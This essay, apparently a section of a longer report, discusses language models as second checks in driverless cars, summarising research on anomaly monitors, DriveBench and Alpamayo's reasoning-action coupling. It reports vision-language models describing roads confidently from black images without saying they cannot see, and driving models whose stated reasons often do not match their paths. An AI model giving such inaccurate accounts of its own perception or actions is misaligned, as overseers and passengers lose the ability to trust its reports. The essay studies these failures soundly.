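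## Language models as a second check in vehicles

Some of the cars in the 2026 recalls apparently detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing, such as trying to pass a rolling roadblock. If a car's perception works but it lacks common sense, a language model might supply it, because its training text covers police officers, fires and floods as well as traffic rules. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that reasoning has replaced sensing as the bottleneck for driverless cars. In its example, when a ball rolls into the street, a standard system detects the ball and the road, but a person also expects a child to run after the ball.

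A language model works best as a second check on a car if perception failures and commonsense failures have separate causes. If they share a cause, the model may fail in the same scenes as the car.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Tesla cars have braked for stop signs printed on billboards. One Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, because a truck was carrying lights that were not in use. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) started from these failures in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* and call such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning odd combinations of familiar things. In their view, the software arguably detected the sign and the lights correctly and missed only the context, so no single component is to blame.

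The researchers built a monitor to supply the context. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "traffic light on a truck". They put the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The model had to assess whether each object was common on the road, could influence the car, and could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. It then classified the scene as normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example in which a car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.

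The researchers ran the tests in a driving simulator, where the anomalies made the car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection. They then repeated the tests with true descriptions of each scene instead of the detector's descriptions. The figures are percentages.

| | Detector's descriptions | True descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard stop signs caught | 94 | 100 |
| Trucks carrying traffic lights caught | 84 | 100 |
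| Strange objects caught, such as an elephant | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms at ordinary stop signs | 9 | 3 |
| False alarms at ordinary traffic lights | 46 | 15 |
| False alarms in all scenes | 22 | 8 |

When given true descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and gave about a third as many false alarms. Most of its errors were therefore perception failures, and the language model could usually draw the right inference from correct descriptions. Even so, a false alarm rate of 8 per cent at two checks a second means one false alarm about every six seconds, and a car that braked for each one would be undrivable.

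The scoring also favours the monitor. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but false alarms were counted per observation. In the trips with anomalies, the monitor gave false alarms on 12 per cent of the other observations. Random alarms at that rate would catch $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72 per cent, of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, which is ten observations. Chance is probably not the main reason the monitor caught anomalies, though, because a simpler monitor, which flagged images that looked unlike ordinary ones, gave false alarms three times as often on the same trips and caught only 48 per cent.

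Some of the detector's mistakes are worrying because it might overrule a car. It once described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and a car that trusted this description might drive through the intersection without stopping. In another scene the description of the billboard was right, but the language model called it normal because a driverless car should be able to obey stop signs. When the researchers listed the objects in a different order, the model's verdict changed.

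Elhafsi and colleagues also compared the language-model monitor with SCOD, a method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's output. SCOD caught 30 per cent of the semantic anomalies and the language model caught 92 per cent. On ordinary trips, SCOD flagged 80 per cent of the object detector's errors and the language model flagged 9 per cent, at similar rates of false alarm. Separate causes would produce this pattern. However, the language model received only a list of phrases from a different detector, not the image or the output of the detector it was meant to check, so it had little chance of detecting a perception error, whatever the cause.

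The researchers tried the same idea on a simulated robot arm that put blocks into bowls. When they added an object that looked like a block or a bowl, the monitor flagged 83 per cent of the trials in which the arm failed and 90 per cent of those in which it succeeded. It could recognize a potentially confusing scene, but it had no information about which of those scenes would make this arm fail.

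Elhafsi and colleagues hoped models that take images directly would lose less of the context, but this has not always worked. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal and said it was a useful safety reminder. It also classified one truck carrying a traffic light as normal without mentioning the light. These failures were selected, so they don't show how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes.

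### What Waymo and NVIDIA have built

Waymo's driving software includes a vision-language model (VLM) alongside a network for quick reactions. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), that network combines camera, lidar and radar data, while the "Driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. A decoder uses both outputs to generate the car's path. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes around it may be clear, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

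Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these signals as "hints" and gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. According to the post, the VLM doesn't drive the car because such models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that they may overlook objects or report ones that are not there. Waymo's post, published three months after the Austin crash that involved a hidden officer, gives no figures for how often the hints are right or how often the car acts on them.

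Waymo also has a separate validation layer, closer to a true checker, that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company concluded a network turning raw sensor data straight into steering commands would not meet its safety standard at its scale. A physical check should stop a car from driving into a visible truck. It would help less with a hidden officer, because a path into an intersection that looks empty breaks no physical limit.

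NVIDIA gives language a larger role. Its Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models for driving, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) credits three contributors with tests on vehicles. A Cosmos-Reason model, from the family NVIDIA trained on physical common sense, first writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. A second network then generates the path from the first model's output.

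In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path depends on the sentence. They changed the decision stated in the sentence and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless rewording. For Alpamayo-1.5, the extra movement averaged 0.64 metres, or 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. For the older Alpamayo-R1, it was 15 per cent. The sentence therefore has some influence on the path, but much less than the images do. A stronger influence would not always be better, since a car should not follow a sentence that would steer it into a wall.

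The models' sentences were also a poor guide to their paths. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 cases. The figures were 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 187 of 202 for AutoVLA, a model from another team that was tested on different scenes. This measure may undercount matches for the Alpamayo models, because a car that moves left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. Checking each sentence against the middle of the path would show whether this explains the result.

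The same study found better evidence that the sentences depend on the images. When a model gave an object as its reason, Manalu and colleagues erased that object from the camera images. In the examples they kept, the new sentence never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new sentence.

### Driving questions without the picture

A useful checker has to respond to the road ahead, not to what roads are usually like. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes. They gave 12 models clear images, images with 15 kinds of damage, and completely black images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to three-option multiple-choice questions about what an object in the scene was doing. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

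| | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without the picture as with it. It could use clues in the questions, each of which named the camera and gave the object's coordinates. For example, a vehicle near the middle of the front view is probably going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers to reduce this problem, since 78.6 per cent of the original answers about the car's own next movement were "going ahead".

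The two Qwen models had nearly the same score with clear images, but the larger one evidently relied on the picture and the smaller one hardly did. Ordinary accuracy would not reveal this difference. GPT-4o's equal totals don't prove that it ignored the picture. It may have used the picture and answered different questions correctly, which comparing individual answers would show. The models are also old, and each answered mostly from a single frame.

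When the question mentioned the damage, for example by referring to a camera crash, many models did worse and more often replied that they could not tell. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on dark images. The models could apparently detect that an image was bad but rarely mentioned it unprompted, much as some models carried out impossible requests even though they could identify the flaw when asked. A driver's assistant is more dangerous if it confidently describes a road it cannot see than if it reports that it cannot see the road.

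Automatic grading did not reveal the problem either. Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score open-ended answers about what the car should do next. GPT-4o received 75.8 out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with black images, because advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds sensible on almost any road.

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six small open models yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view. At junctions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 87 per cent of the questions about visible things but only 57 per cent of those about hazards. PaliGemma's scores were 78 and 38 per cent. The researchers conclude that the main limitation is turning what a model sees into a safe decision. If so, these models lack the common sense they are supposed to supply, although InternVL3 scored 81 per cent on hazards. The researchers produced the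 answer key by applying formulas to existing labels, so some errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as a hazard.

The study also shows why a checker needs testing on scenes without a hazard. Moondream said yes to 85 per cent of the junction questions where yes was correct, but also to 54.5 per cent of those where the answer was no. Its score on the selectivity measure used for the paired car wash questions is therefore $0.85 - 0.545 = 0.305$, compared with 0.575 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

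Gangisetty and colleagues then added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and found that the models changed 29 per cent of their answers on average. They treat this as low, but some answers should stay the same in any weather, such as whether there is a pedestrian on the crossing. A model that changed its answers at random would also score higher on this measure. The share of correct answers before and after the change would be more informative.

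Good driving scores can be as misleading as good answers. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (de Zarzà, 2026) found that a policy of always choosing "slow" did better in simulation than a program that calculated its actions from the geometry of the scene. Several vision-language models gave nearly the same command whatever the image showed. When de Zarzà mirrored the images, models that recognized hazards ahead still failed to swap left and right consistently. A simple program that used only the image estimated the gap to the car in front to within 9 centimetres on average and handled the mirrored images perfectly, so the images contained enough information for both tasks.

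### When the driver and the checker fail together

Even a mediocre checker helps if it fails in different scenes from the driving software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes an error in 1 of 1,000 unusual scenes and the checker misses 1 error in 10. If the two fail independently, the chance that an error gets through is

$$p\,m = 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 scene in 10,000. Here $p$ is the software's error rate and $m$ is the share of errors that the checker misses.

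Now suppose that a fifth of the driving errors also defeat the checker for the same reason. For example, both networks may have learned that a stop sign is always real. In 100,000 unusual scenes, the software makes 100 errors. The checker misses all 20 of the shared ones and a tenth of the other 80, which makes 28. With $\beta$ for the shared fraction,

$$p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m] = 0.001 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.00028,$$

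or 2.8 scenes in 10,000, nearly three times as many as before.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. For example, if two smoke alarms are on the same fuse, the second protects against a fault in the first but not against a blown fuse. The next table uses the same invented numbers to show why the overlap in failures matters more than the checker's general quality.

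| | Undetected errors per 10,000 unusual scenes |
|---|---|
| A fifth of errors shared, checker misses 1 in 10 of the rest | 2.8 |
| A fifth shared, checker misses 1 in 20 of the rest | 2.4 |
| A fifth shared, checker misses none of the rest | 2.0 |
| A tenth shared, checker misses 1 in 10 of the rest | 1.9 |

Halving the overlap does more good than making the checker perfect on everything else.

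A checker can share weaknesses with the driving software in several ways. A checker that works from the software's list of objects can't warn about a pedestrian missing from that list. If it uses the same cameras, smoke may obscure the view for both. Two models with different inputs may still share training data, or one may be derived from the other. At Waymo, the Driver, the Simulator used to test it and the Critic used to detect bad driving all derive from one foundation model. Waymo presents the Critic as a protection against a Driver "grading its own homework". But if the foundation model had never learned that an officer's order to stop still applies after the officer disappears behind a bus, the Driver might set off and the Critic might not flag the error.

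The overlap may be smaller than this suggests. Waymo trains the Critic for a different task, and a system that reviews a recording can use later events that the car couldn't yet know about. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities. Its two posts don't report how many of the Driver's known errors the Critic missed, which would show how large the overlap is.

The emergency brake that Uber switched off in its Volvo was a much simpler check, and it would probably have prevented the Tempe collision. It had no common sense, but it used its own radar and software, so it was unlikely to fail just because Uber's software did.

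### Tests, incident reports and safety cases

The invented example also shows how a test can miss the overlap. The checker may miss 10 per cent of the hazards in a set of difficult scenes staged by engineers, but it will miss 28 per cent when they replay scenes in which the driving software actually went wrong. The second figure is what matters because a checker is useful only when the software is wrong.

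To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses fewer than 10 per cent of such errors, engineers would need it to catch the error in 29 replays in a row, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. They should also pair each replay with a version in which the hazard is absent. Repeating the test with a black or mirrored image would show whether the warnings depend on the camera.

Incident reports could supply the missing evidence about overlap. For each serious error, a company could state what the driving software recorded, what the checker received, whether the checker gave a warning and whether the car acted on it. Waymo's recall filings of 2026 contain almost none of this. The model's written statements from the time would not be enough, because the Alpamayo tests show that they may not describe what the car did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey,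 similarly recommends distinguishing language that a system uses to plan from language that explains a decision afterwards.

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its design can't cope with a situation. The standard calls such a gap a functional insufficiency, the term that NHTSA's administrator used in his July letter about emergency scenes. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, including ones they don't yet know about, and reduce the risk. Listing "traffic officer" as one of these conditions would be too coarse, because losing track of the officer and misunderstanding the order are different insufficiencies. A language model might compensate for the second but not the first.

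UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for a driverless vehicle, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't prescribe a design, so a developer may use a language model as a safeguard but has to justify relying on it. A developer who multiplies two failure rates, as in the first calculation above, is claiming that the failures are independent and should have to support that claim with replayed errors. The structure of current designs can't replace that evidence. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of connecting a vision-language model to a car's controls and finds none with a safety guarantee built into its structure.

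UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions once vehicles are on the road. The share of driving errors that the checker missed would be a good measure to track. If the safety case was based on a figure of 10 per cent and the fleet's record showed 28 per cent, its argument would no longer be valid, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

### What each view would recommend

Someone who holds the single-cause view should expect the two networks to fail on many of the same scenes, because a scene unlike the training examples would tend to cause errors in both. The best second check would then be something that does not learn from examples, such as an emergency brake with its own radar, a rule to stop and wait, or a person who can take over remotely. But a brake can't interpret an officer's signal, and a rule to stop whenever the scene is odd would leave cars blocking the road.

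If perception and commonsense failures have separate causes, adding a language model is a sensible way to catch errors of inference, but a car would also need a different monitor for errors of perception. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend combining the two for a similar reason. Their results with true descriptions also suggest giving the language model a list of objects confirmed by lidar and radar, instead of relying on its reading of the camera image. Engineers would then test each monitor on the kind of error it is meant to catch.

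On the mixed view, engineers should measure the overlap separately for each type of error and rely on the language model only where the overlap is small. They should write down their predictions before the replays. They might predict little overlap for a truck carrying traffic lights, because general knowledge is enough to interpret the scene once it is described correctly. They might predict a large overlap for a familiar road sign with one altered detail, because both networks could identify it as the usual version. If the replays showed the same overlap for both, the engineers would have to give up that account of which errors share a cause.
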